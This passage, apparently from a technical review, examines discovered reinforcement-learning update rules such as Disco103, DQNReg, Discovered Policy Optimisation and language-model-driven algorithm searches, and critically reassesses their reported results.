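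At the start of the search, the meta-network has random weights and its targets are meaningless. Hundreds of agents train in parallel in separate environments, all using the same meta-network. A meta-gradient based on their performance improves the meta-network. According to Gaspard, each agent in DiscoRL's search trained for 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps before a new one replaced it, so agents early and late in training shaped the rule at the same time. Kirsch and colleagues had traced some of MetaGenRL's failures on LunarLander to a shortage of agents early in training.

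Oh and colleagues reduced the memory needed to compute meta-gradients by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all, using lower-precision arithmetic in places, and moving some parameters out of the processors' memory. They also made every run exactly repeatable, which helped them recover from hardware faults.

They then examined what the free predictions had come to represent. The predictions identified important events a moderate time ahead, such as a large reward or a change in how random the policy would be. An ordinary value estimate doesn't distinguish between such events. Without discounting, for example, one reward of 10 and ten rewards of 1 have the same value, but an agent may need to prepare for them differently. Luo points out that this analysis used an earlier version of the rule than the one released.

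### From 57 environments to 103

Oh and colleagues discovered the earlier version, Disco57, on the standard set of 57 Atari games. They then added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks in three-dimensional worlds, and repeated the search. This produced Disco103, named after its 103 training environments.

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Benchmarks left for testing |
|---|---|---|
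| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | the same 57, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

Crafter is a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools, NetHack is a long and difficult dungeon game, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. Oh and colleagues call these tests "zero-shot", although each agent still has to learn from scratch.

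The Atari results are the weakest evidence that the rule is generally better, because the search tuned Disco57 to do well on those games. A defender could reply that people have also spent years tuning their algorithms to Atari. Tests on new benchmarks avoid this dispute. Oh and colleagues report that the rules perform well there, even though the observations and actions are radically different from those used in discovery. The rules also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than any in the search. LPG had also transferred to new kinds of task, so the advance is in how well the agents perform after the transfer.

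Oh and colleagues also report that the discovered rule gets stronger as the search uses more experience and more numerous, diverse and complex environments. Kirsch and colleagues had found no such gain for MetaGenRL when they went from one machine to four. Comparing Disco57 with Disco103 cannot show which property of the environments matters most, because Disco103 adds 46 environments that are also more challenging than Atari and of different kinds.

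### The price of discovery

Luo and Gaspard both report that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of TPUv3, an older Google chip. That is 122,880 core-hours, or about 14 years on a single core. Gaspard adds that the best reported version of Disco57 took about 600 million steps per game, or roughly 34 billion across all games.

Houthooft and colleagues used about 50 billion steps, more than DiscoRL, to evolve one loss for one kind of jointed arm. The steps involve different amounts of work, since an Atari agent processes images with a large network and the arm's agent reads a few joint angles. Still, DiscoRL produced a rule for a very wide range of tasks from a similar number of steps. One likely reason is that it used meta-gradients, while Houthooft and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES).

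Anyone can use Disco103 without repeating the search that discovered it, because its weights are public under an open licence. A laboratory that wanted a different rule, such as one with different inputs, would have to run a new search.

### A memory for the size of rewards

Luo investigated what Disco103's lifetime memory does by training agents on Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to meet a ball falling down a small grid. Luo multiplied the rewards by seven different factors, from 0.001 to 1,000. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 does not change which policy is best, but it can ruin training because larger rewards often produce larger updates. On Luo's scoring scale, 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

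With the memory working normally, agents scored at least 0.8 at every factor, a range of six orders of magnitude. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, they reached 0.8 only at factors from 1 to 1,000, a range of three. The running averages also helped, since freezing them early in training, with the memory left alone, reduced the range to four orders of magnitude.

The effect depends on the game. On a version of Catch with denser rewards, the range again fell from six orders of magnitude to three, but on a longer version it fell only from three to two. In MinAtar's Breakout, agents kept their performance at all five factors tested, with or without the memory.

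The lower end of the six-order range is also less certain than it appears. In a second experiment on Catch, with the same length of training but a different graphics card, normal agents at a factor of 0.001 averaged only 0.68 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.91), which would have missed the threshold.

The second experiment also hints at what the memory contains. Luo trained donor agents for 400 updates with rewards at one extreme or the other, then copied their memory into new agents whose rewards were multiplied by 0.001. Luo let the memory keep changing in some of these agents and restored the donor's version after every update in others.

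| Factor in the donor's training | Score when the memory could change | Score when Luo kept restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (matching) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 (opposite) | 0.53 | 0.02 |

A memory from the right reward scale helped even when it could not change, but one from the wrong scale hurt performance badly unless the agent could revise it. This suggests that the memory stores something about how large rewards usually are. For new agents with rewards multiplied by 1,000, the donor made almost no difference.

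Hand-designed methods can also deal with reward size. PopArt, which keeps value estimates on a standard scale, raised A2C's score from 0.002 to 0.996 when rewards were multiplied by 1,000. When they were multiplied by 0.001, A2C scored near zero with or without PopArt, so the discovered rule coped with very small rewards where PopArt did not help. A simpler method, used by Houthooft and colleagues, is to divide rewards by their running standard deviation before any rule receives them. This removes the difference in scale, so the discovered rule's memory is convenient but probably not the only way to get this benefit.

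### After the task changes

Luo next tested how quickly agents recover when a familiar task changes. Agents played Catch for 87,000 steps, then trained for another 87,000 with either the controls reversed or the reward moved. At first Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN.

Much of that lead came from old data in DQN's replay buffer. Both methods train on samples of stored experience, but Disco103's buffer held 28,672 steps and DQN's held 100,000. Halfway through the second period, 57% of the steps in a full DQN buffer would still come from before the change, while the smaller buffer would have discarded all of them. If the change reversed the controls, an agent training on those old steps learns to move the wrong way. Luo therefore also ran DQN with a buffer the size of Disco103's, and with a large buffer that was emptied when the change occurred.

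| Change | DQN's buffer | Disco103's average score minus DQN's | DQN runs that reached 0.9 | Disco103 runs that reached 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls reversed | 100,000 steps | +0.516 | 0 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Controls reversed | 28,672 steps | −0.090 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Controls reversed | emptied | −0.315 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Reward moved | 100,000 steps | +0.484 | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
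| Reward moved | 28,672 steps | +0.070 | 4 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Reward moved | emptied | −0.090 | 6 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

With buffers of equal size, DQN recovered better from reversed controls, and Disco103 kept a small lead when the reward moved. The summary of Luo's paper mentions only that the ranking flipped, which is true for one of the two changes. When emptying the buffer gave DQN the higher average after the reward moved, only a third of its runs ever reached 0.9, while every Disco103 run did. Emptying the buffer also requires knowing when the task has changed, and Disco103 did not get the same help.

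A2C and PPO do not keep a large store of old experience, so stale data cannot explain Disco103's lead over them. When Luo reversed the controls in MinAtar Breakout, Disco103's return fell from 9.8 before the change to 8.8 at the end of training, while A2C and PPO finished at 5.2 and 5.3. On Catch with left and right reversed in the observations, Disco103 finished at 0.99 and A2C at 0.33. Agents whose memory Luo had frozen also recovered fully, so the recovery did not depend on the memory continuing to change.

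### Other small tasks

Catch is very different from the conditions in which DeepMind discovered the rule. The agents there lived for at least 20 million steps and learned from images, while Luo's agents saw a small grid and usually trained for between 100,000 and about a million steps. That Disco103 works at all in this setting is a sign of real generality. Its results against standard algorithms were mixed:

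| Task and measure | Disco103 | A2C | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch on a large grid, final score | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.908 | 0.884 |
| The same, steps to approach its own final score | 133,000 | 351,000 | 245,000 | 262,000 |
| Catch with a bouncing ball and no episodes, reward rate | 0.94 | 0.01 | not given | 0.77 |
| Tracking, also without episodes, reward rate | 0.73 | not given | not given | 0.96 |
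| DeepSea at depth 12, runs solved out of 15 | 12 | 11 | fewer than 8 | 11 |

On the large grid, Disco103 learned about twice as fast as the others or faster, though its final score was too close to A2C's to tell which was better. A2C's near-zero score in the game with a bouncing ball is little evidence about the discovered rule, because this A2C set-up relied on end-of-episode signals. When Luo hid that signal in ordinary Catch, the set-up's score dropped from 0.996 to 0.001. Sending it an artificial signal every 29 steps brought the score back to 0.992.

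DeepSea tests exploration by requiring the agent to make a long series of correct moves to find the reward. The number of moves grows with the depth of the grid. Luo counted how many runs found the reward within 12,000 episodes, and ran a policy that moved at random for comparison.

| Depth | Disco103 | A2C | DQN | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 100 of 100 |
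| 14 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 75 of 100 |
| 16 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 32 of 100 |

At every depth, agents trained under Disco103 found the reward less often than random moves did. This is probably because an agent that starts to favour some moves before it has found any reward is less likely to stumble on the right sequence. DQN has the same problem, and A2C does about as well as random moves. This test gives no evidence that DiscoRL's search produced a rule that explores systematically, although OpenAI had hoped that a learned loss would make hand-designed exploration bonuses unnecessary.

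Luo also compared Disco103 with PPO on two MinAtar games at five reward scales, giving each method 464,000 steps. On Breakout, Disco103 had the higher average at every scale, but the uncertainty was too large to show a clear lead at any of them. On Freeway, PPO was clearly ahead at two scales, and neither method was clearly ahead at the other three.

In the audit's one attempt at a full Atari game, Pong, none of 30 agents improved noticeably. After a million steps, the first layer of the network no longer responded to any of the 18 test images, and an agent in that state cannot tell what is on the screen. The cause could be the network, the step size or Luo's reimplementation in different software, so the result is not evidence against DeepMind's Atari scores. But the audit only describes how the rule behaves on small problems and has not tested the claims that made DiscoRL well known.

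### Learning alongside another learner

DeepMind discovered Disco103 in environments with a single learning agent. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) applies the rule to teams, where each agent's situation keeps changing because its partner is also learning. The main baseline is MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO. Luo and Li present their results as five "laws", most of which favor the discovered rule, but several look weaker when compared with other numbers in the same paper.

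In the first experiments, on three simple tasks with moving particles, Disco103 had a lower average return than MAPPO in all 24 pairs of runs. Poor settings probably don't explain its difficulties. In two later tasks, Luo and Li searched over learning rates and exploration settings, and the best ones they found barely improved Disco103 and helped MAPPO more.

The most favourable claim concerns a navigation task in which two agents must each reach a goal. Disco103 was far behind after 131,080 steps, but after about a million it had a higher team return than MAPPO, 1.83 against 1.74. Luo and Li call this a reversal. One of their statistical tests puts the lead just inside the usual threshold for significance and another puts it just outside (p = 0.053). More importantly, the return does not measure whether the team finished the job:

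| After about a million steps | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Team return | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| Both agents at their goals, with the partner they trained with | 68% | 95% |
| Both agents at their goals, with unfamiliar partners | 46% | 95% |

An agent earns return for getting closer to a goal even if it never arrives. Luo and Li suggest that pairs of Disco103 agents settled on compromises that kept their distances to the goals small. Someone who needed two robots to reach two places would choose MAPPO.

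Luo and Li also compared Disco103 with MAPPO in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver soup. With the partners they had trained with, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 and Disco103 agents 2.8. With ten unfamiliar partners, however, Disco103 agents averaged 10.0 and MAPPO agents 3.0. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO pairs learn rigid habits that make them collide with unfamiliar partners, whereas the discovered rule keeps agents flexible. Their movement records support the part about collisions, since MAPPO agents and unfamiliar partners blocked each other in 28% of time steps, compared with 13% for Disco103 agents.

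The claim about flexibility has less support. Before any training, the same networks scored about 13 with those unfamiliar partners, so both methods made their agents worse teammates, though Disco103 lowered the score less. Two of the ten partners were scripted cooks that could make soup without help. Disco103 agents scored 47 with each of them, which contributes 9.4 points to their ten-partner average of 10.0. These agents mostly succeed by leaving a competent partner alone, which is easier for an agent that has learned little. But that cannot be the full explanation, because agents trained with OPEN, a learned optimiser from 2024, scored almost nothing with their own partners, and their scores with unfamiliar partners still fell further than Disco103's.

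Luo and Li also claim a "scaling law". In their task, two agents fly in formation, and the leader shelters the other from the wind by an amount the experimenters can adjust. At each setting, they compared agents whose partner learned from their shared experience with agents whose partner learned in a separate copy of the world. Disco103 did much better with shared experience, while MAPPO performed about equally in both cases. The difference between the two methods grew steadily from 0.48 to 0.84 as the sheltering effect increased.

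The trend is clear on this task, but the difference is already 0.48 with no sheltering, so more than half of the largest difference has some cause other than the physical link that the law describes. The difference also measures sensitivity, not skill. MAPPO had the higher average return during training at every strength and with both kinds of partner.

Luo and Li argue that a learning partner makes Disco103's free predictions almost uninformative, but a number they give as evidence cannot be right as it stands. They report an entropy of 8.485 and describe it as the maximum for the agent's 600 categories. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and with 600 categories it cannot exceed the natural logarithm of 600, about 6.4. The predictions may still be almost uninformative, but this figure does not establish that.

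The paper's most useful contribution may be its method of measurement. In the shorter navigation runs, a Disco103 team's return rose by 1.07. When Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before any training. Almost all of the improvement had come from the partner, or from habits that worked only within that pair. Judging by the team's return alone would have overstated how much skill the agent gained from the discovered rule.

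### Discovery on random games

DiscoRL gets stronger with more environments, but people had to design all 103 of them. For GREMLIN, Gaspard ran the same kind of search on random neural networks, and a computer can generate as many of those as needed.

A game's state is a list of 32 numbers, and the agent has four actions. One random network computes the next state from the current state and the action. A second represents a hidden strategy, and the agent loses half a point whenever it departs from that strategy. A third adds or subtracts up to half a point depending on the resulting state. An agent that reaches a state worth 0.2 receives 0.2 if it followed the hidden strategy and −0.3 if it didn't. Each episode lasts 128 steps.

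Many random games are useless for studying learning, so Gaspard kept only those in which Double DQN clearly beat both the best single action and the best repeating pattern of actions. Gaspard then chose 16 games for the search from the first 48 that passed.

The search then ran for 224.8 million steps on eight graphics cards. Each agent trained for between 100,000 and a million steps, far fewer than DiscoRL's agents did.

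On the 16 training games, new agents trained under the finished rule closed between 88% and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN, depending on how Gaspard had selected the games. On four random games that the search had not used, they closed 96% of the gap on average and beat DQN on one. DQN did better on the other 25 of the 26 test games. The selection may have favored DQN, since a random game was included only if a closely related method succeeded on it.

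The other six test games are ones that people designed. Gaspard trained five agents per method on each, for 4 million steps, and included Disco103 in the comparison. These are the average returns:

| Game | GREMLIN's untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
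| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Experience in random games carried over to all six games to some extent, but the improvement was unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents using the discovered rule came close to DQN's average, and the other two did worse than agents using the untrained rule. These results also come from a single discovery run.

Disco103 beat DQN on two of the six games, Qbert and Seaquest. Its lead on Qbert was large, but on Seaquest scores varied so much among the five agents trained with each method that the difference could easily be chance. On Breakout it barely improved on the untrained rule, even though Breakout is one of the 57 Atari games DeepMind used to discover Disco103.

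However, unlike the agents in DeepMind's search, the agents in this test had small networks and received the 128 numbers in the game console's memory instead of the screen. They also trained for less time than even the shortest-lived agents in that search, and some were still improving. Disco103's average score on Qbert rose from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 after 4 million.

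## Can a discovered rule be written as a formula or as code?

Anyone can use Disco103, but it comes as a file of network weights, and Luo had to train many agents to get even a rough idea of what its memory stores. A short formula is much easier to work with because a programmer can add it to existing software in a few lines, and a researcher can work out on paper what each term does. Parker-Holder and colleagues distinguish neural losses, where the search adjusts network weights, from symbolic losses, where it builds an expression out of basic operations.

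### Evolving a formula

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for symbolic losses directly. They represented each loss as a graph. Some nodes supply inputs, such as the reward, the discount factor γ and the outputs of the agent's Q-network. Other nodes combine these with operations such as addition, logarithm or maximum, and the last node gives the loss. For example, the loss of DQN is

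δ², where δ = Q(s, a) − Y and Y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

and the Q in the target Y comes from an older copy of the network. Every node also has a type, such as state, action or number, which rules out meaningless combinations and lets the same loss run on tasks with different observations.

Evolution strategies (ES) and meta-gradients both need parameters that they can change by small amounts, but an operation in a graph, such as a maximum, can't be changed slightly. Co-Reyes and colleagues therefore used an older style of evolution. Their program keeps a population of 300 losses. It repeatedly picks 25 at random, copies the best of them, replaces one node in the copy with a random operation, and removes the oldest loss. To score a loss, it trains agents from scratch on a few small tasks and averages their returns over all of training, so a loss that trains agents quickly scores higher than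 one that produces good returns only late in training.

Most of these changes are useless, so much of the method is designed to avoid training agents with them. The program runs each new loss on ten sets of random inputs and compares the outputs with those of earlier losses. By the end of a search, about 70% of proposed losses were equivalent to ones already scored. The rest were first tested by using them to train an agent to balance a pole, and about 40% failed. One search evaluated around 20,000 losses in about 72 hours on 300 processors.

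When the search started from random graphs and used pole balancing and LunarLander as training tasks, it rediscovered DQN's loss exactly. With pole balancing alone, it found the same formula without the discount factor γ. Agents evidently did not need discounting to master that task, so including it gave a loss no advantage in the search.

Starting from DQN's loss instead of random graphs raised the final training score by 40%. A search of this kind on three grid-world tasks produced a loss called DQNReg:

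L = δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a)

The extra term lowers the estimated value of the action the agent took. DQN tends to overestimate values because its target uses the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high.

The formula is simple enough to analyse by hand. Setting its slope with respect to Q(s, a) to zero gives Q(s, a) = Y − 0.05. If the agent stored its estimates in a table, DQNReg would have the same effect as running DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. Over a long task with γ = 0.99, these subtractions add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. This is consistent with the measurements of Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which DQNReg's estimates stayed well below the true values and never converged to them. An agent can still choose well when all its estimates are too low, because it only compares actions. A small penalty per step may even help in a grid world, where a shorter route to the goal is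 better. But the effect depends on the size of the rewards, because a penalty of 0.05 is large if the reward for reaching the goal is 0.1 and negligible if it is 1,000. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that the coefficient might need tuning for each environment.

"Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" compares DQNReg with two methods that people designed in 2020. Conservative Q-learning also adds a term in Q to the usual loss, but its term raises the estimate for the recorded action relative to the others, while DQNReg's lowers it. M-DQN adds the scaled logarithm of the action's probability to the reward. That logarithm is never positive, so M-DQN, like DQNReg, in effect lowers each reward, but it does so more for unlikely actions. The search found a cruder version of an idea that researchers were working on at the same time.

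On the small control and grid-world tasks, DQNReg matched or beat DQN and Double DQN almost everywhere, including on tasks not used in the search. It also had the highest score on all four Atari games that Co-Reyes and colleagues report. On Road Runner it scored 65,516, compared with 44,127 for the best of three standard methods. However, four games is a small sample, and the comparison uses DQNReg's best snapshot from training and takes the other methods' scores from earlier papers.

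Their search covers only agents that learn Q-values and choose from a fixed list of actions. *Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (2022) extends the approach to actor-critic losses with a method called MetaPG. According to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), MetaPG selects for performance, generalisation and stability at once. It represents each loss as a graph of up to 80 nodes, which allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ different losses. A search that tries tens of thousands of them depends heavily on its starting point, and MetaPG can start from SAC, a standard actor-critic method.

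### Reading a formula off a network

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with evolution strategies instead of searching through formulas. They then plotted what the network computed and wrote a formula with the same main features.

The network replaces only PPO's drift function, the penalty on large policy changes. *Mirror Learning* (2022) proves that a rule of this form improves the policy at every update and converges to an optimal one, provided the penalty meets the same mild conditions as PPO's, such as never being negative. The proof assumes that each update finds the true maximum of its objective. Real agents take a few gradient steps on noisy data, so the theorem rules out some bad penalties but doesn't guarantee that any particular training run will improve.

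Lu and colleagues built these conditions into the network and added PPO's penalty to its output. If PPO's penalty had been the best possible, ES could have left the network's contribution at zero. They trained the network on one simulated robot, the four-legged Ant, selecting for the return at the end of training. The search used 32 variants in each of 672 generations, or about 21,500 training runs of 30 million steps each, and took two days on four graphics cards.

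The learned penalty depends on just two quantities, the advantage A and the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities, so Lu and colleagues could draw it as a heat map. Networks trained on other robots had similar maps. From the features that kept appearing, they wrote this penalty:

- if A ≥ 0: max(0, x − 2 tanh(x/2)), with x = (ρ − 1)A
- if A < 0: max(0, x − 0.6 tanh(x/0.6)), with x = A log ρ

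They call the network Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO) and the formula Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). Language model researchers use "DPO" for an unrelated method, direct preference optimisation.

As with PPO, the agent maximises ρA minus the penalty. The slope of that objective with respect to ρ shows what an update does. If the slope is positive, the update makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. These are the slopes for PPO with ε = 0.2 and for the new formula:

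| Advantage A | Ratio ρ so far | PPO's slope | DPO's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

The last row shows the main discovery. The action looked bad, and earlier updates have already halved its probability. PPO leaves the probability there, but DPO raises it again. For an advantage of −1, the slope changes sign at a ratio of about 0.56, so the agent uses the action less without giving it up. Lu and colleagues call this rollback.

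"Discovered Policy Optimisation" describes the discovered rule as cautious about actions that looked good. That is true when the advantage is very large, and so possibly a critic error, because the slope is smaller at A = 10 than at A = 1. At an ordinary advantage of 1, however, DPO keeps raising the action's probability well past the point where PPO stops.

Together, these features keep the policy more varied during training, without the usual bonus for randomness.

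In ten runs per task, LPO and DPO both beat PPO on most of the simulated robots, although all three methods used settings that people had chosen for PPO and the search had used only the Ant. DPO, the formula, did as well as LPO, the network. The formula also let Lu and colleagues test which parts of the network mattered. The heat map had two sharp spikes near ρ = 1, but adding similar spikes to the formula didn't improve it, so they are probably a side effect of how the network was built.

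Including PPO in the starting point was important. Lu and colleagues trained a larger network without PPO's penalty inside it, on several robots, using 350 of Google's TPU chips for two days. This network developed something like PPO's clip, though only for negative advantages, and trained agents much less well than LPO. They also warn that the discovered rule may be fitted to details of the PPO software they built it on.

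### Language models as inventors

A random change to a program usually breaks it, which is why Co-Reyes and colleagues had to discard so many candidates. A language model is trained on a great deal of working code, so it can propose changes that at least make sense. The search usually starts from a rule that already works. The model receives the rule's code, a description of the inputs and the scores of earlier attempts, and writes a new version. Another program trains agents with this version, and the results go into the next request. Goldie and colleagues say that such searches usually test tens of rules, compared with thousands in symbolic evolution.

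Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, combined this with an evolving population and let the language model rewrite the whole procedure that turns experience into updates. In 65% of cases the model rewrote one component of an existing rule. In the rest it combined two rules, chosen because they scored well and their code differed. They wanted unfamiliar rules, so they banned standard techniques during the search, including actor-critic methods and bootstrapping.

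Scoring one rule required training 25 agents, five on each of five tasks. Each search ran for ten generations, and one generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics cards. Two searches used GPT-5.2 and two used Claude 4.5 Opus. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2's best rules finished between 0.65 and 0.69 and Claude's between 0.37 and 0.47, so the final tests include only GPT-5.2's rules.

One of them, called CG-FPD, trains a network to predict what happens after each action. It uses this network to plan a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plans. The other selected rule also plans with a learned model of the environment, but improves the policy by differentiating through the predicted steps. These are the average returns of CG-FPD's agents and those of standard methods:

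| Task | Used in the search? | CG-FPD | PPO | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | yes | −106 | −128 | −134 (A2C) |
| LunarLander | yes | 241 | 247 | 250 (DQN) |
| Acrobot | yes | −91 | −64 | −62 (DQN) |
| HalfCheetah | yes | 2,408 | 1,579 | 4,989 (SAC) |
| Swimmer | no | 248 | 95 | 88 (SAC) |
| Reacher | no | −2.7 | −3.2 | −2.1 (SAC) |
| Walker2d | no | 1,604 | 3,163 | 4,595 (SAC) |
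| Pusher | no | −27.2 | −25.5 | −25.5 (SAC) |

Every method got a perfect score on two other tasks, CartPole and Inverted Pendulum. Overall, CG-FPD beat PPO on four tasks, lost on four and tied on two. It beat every baseline only on MountainCar and Swimmer.

Two features of the test favour the discovered rules. Each score comes from the best point in a training run, and the agents often got worse afterwards. Sygkounas and colleagues also tuned the rules' internal constants separately for each task, including the five tasks that the search had not used. They had the language model suggest a range for each constant, then tried random values within it. The main text describes no such tuning for the baselines.

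Sygkounas and colleagues also tried adding one of the banned ingredients, a value estimate trained by bootstrapping, to CG-FPD. On the three tasks they report figures for, results varied less between runs, but the best scores fell, for example from 241 to 195 on LunarLander. They conclude that the lack of a value estimate was not limiting the rule's performance. They concede that both rules are new combinations of known mechanisms. With bootstrapping and actor-critic methods banned, the language model drew on planning with a learned model, another established branch of reinforcement learning.

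### A search for ways to train language models

Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, for instance to make a model better at mathematics. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same problem several times and each answer receives a reward R. Instead of using a critic, GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from R and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update then resembles PPO's. If one answer out of eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38.

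*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model Gemini-3-pro-preview to look for improvements to GRPO. Its system, POISE, keeps an archive of every variant with its code, scores, ancestry and a diagnosis of why it did well or badly. In each round, the language model reads part of the archive, proposes several changes and ranks them. The system then implements the most promising one, checks that the code matches the proposal, runs the training and adds a diagnosis to the archive.

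It chooses which variants to develop partly by estimating how good their descendants could be. This mattered because in 11 of 21 rounds, the best descendant did not come from the highest-scoring parent selected. For example, the overall winner descended from a variant that scored 44.2, well below GRPO's 47.8.

All the experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from 2024, on 5,000 school mathematics problems. Xia and colleagues compared GRPO with 63 variants on six sets of test problems. These are the percentages solved by GRPO and by the winner, VM-AV-GRPO:

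| Test set | How they counted a problem as solved | GRPO | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | any of 32 attempts correct | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | any of 32 attempts correct | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| AMC | any of 32 attempts correct | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| MATH-500 | single attempt | 72.4 | 73.6 |
| Minerva | single attempt | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| OlympiadBench | single attempt | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| Weighted average | | 47.8 | 52.5 |

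Most of the gain in the weighted average comes from AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition where the score rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, or from 8 solved problems to 13. Scores barely changed on the three larger sets, where the model had one attempt at each problem.

The search also used the same weighted average to select variants. Luck affects every score, and the highest of 63 probably benefited from more luck than average. Testing the winner on new problems or training it several times would show how much of the improvement is real.

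Xia and colleagues credit the winner's success to two mechanisms. One is "validity masking", which leaves badly formatted answers out of the average. Suppose a badly formatted answer earns −1 and a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0. If a group contains four of each, the average is −0.5, and GRPO would reward the model for giving wrong answers in the right format. With masking, the average is 0, so the wrong answers get an advantage of zero.

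The other mechanism, "analytic-variance scaling", is less convincing. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, it divides by the square root of (the average of R² minus the square of the average R). This is the standard deviation that GRPO already uses, written another way, apart from a minimum value that prevents division by very small numbers. An earlier variant in the same line calculated its scaling over the whole batch of problems, so the search seems to have moved away from GRPO's scaling and then returned to it. The first variant with the new name scored 50.9, but if the code matches the formulas, its improvement over GRPO must come from something else. That variant also had a stricter format penalty and a weaker bonus for randomness. Xia and colleagues say that the gain reflects several changes together and that their explanations are hypotheses.

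In a further experiment, they told the system in ordinary language to look for rules that shorten the model's answers without reducing their accuracy. Six of ten new variants reduced the average length. The best balance came from a rule that rewards brevity only in correct answers, and mostly on problems the model usually solves. It cut the average answer from 474 words to 336 and scored 51.7.

### Comparing the methods

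These papers differ in their tasks, budgets and baselines, so their results cannot show which kind of search is best. In their 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues applied several methods to the same learning problems:

- *Black-box learning* trains a network with ES or meta-gradients.
- *Distillation* trains a second network, of the same size or half as wide, to imitate the first.
- *Symbolic distillation* uses evolution to find a formula that imitates the network, automating what Lu and colleagues had done by eye.
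- *Language model proposals* come from o3-mini, which starts from a rule that people designed.

They left out the kind of direct symbolic search that Co-Reyes and colleagues used, because it needs too many training runs. It also uses graphics cards inefficiently, since they work best when all candidates perform the same sequence of operations.

Some of the rules they tried to learn were optimisers, which replace the formula that turns a gradient into a change of parameters. The most elaborate was OPEN, whose inputs include how far training has progressed and how inactive each neuron is. The best method depended on the rule:

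| Rule to be learned | Best on the meta-training tasks | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's penalty | networks, with the language model clearly behind | language model best |
| A simple optimiser with few inputs | language model | language model best |
| OPEN without memory | networks | networks best, language model and formulas failed |
| OPEN with memory | the original network | language model better than the original network |
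| Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) | not compared | distilled networks had a higher average than the original |

The language model succeeded with rules close to ones people had already designed. Its versions of PPO's penalty closely resembled PPO's own, and its best replacement for the version of OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam, the standard optimiser. People have refined both PPO's penalty and Adam over many tasks, so similar rules are likely to transfer. When the language model had to use OPEN's long list of inputs, it could not combine them into a working rule, even with a description of each one. Goldie and colleagues did not try it on LPG because no hand-designed rule has the same unusual inputs and outputs, so the language model would have had nothing to start from.

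Goldie and colleagues found little evidence that formulas transfer better than networks. Earlier researchers had suggested they would, because a formula has less room to memorise the training tasks. Symbolic distillation did about as well as the networks on PPO's penalty, struggled with eight inputs and failed with more. On new tasks, two of the formulas produced invalid numbers instead of returns. Copying a network into another of the same size more often gave a small improvement.

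The methods also differ in what they cost and in how easily people can understand the result. Goldie and colleagues rate them as follows:

| Method | New experience needed | Search time | Readability | Copes with complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | a lot | slow | bad | best |
| Distillation, same size | none | slow | bad | good |
| Distillation, smaller | none | medium | bad | good |
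| Symbolic distillation | none | medium to slow | medium | bad |
| Language model | little | fast | good | medium |

Distillation needs no new experience because the second network or formula learns from made-up inputs, but it does require a trained original network. Formulas from symbolic distillation rate only "medium" for readability because they tend to contain many unexplained constants, whereas a language model describes its idea as it writes the code.

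Based on these results, Goldie and colleagues recommend asking a language model for a rule when the rule has few inputs or easily understood ones and a good rule is available as a starting point. For a rule with many inputs, they recommend training a network, then trying to distill it into another network of the same size if the rule has no long-running memory.

Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once, and they tuned the settings of the language model's rules for each test environment, which a user could not always do. The o3-mini model dates from early 2025, so later models may not fail with OPEN as it did.

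### A benchmark for rule-writing agents

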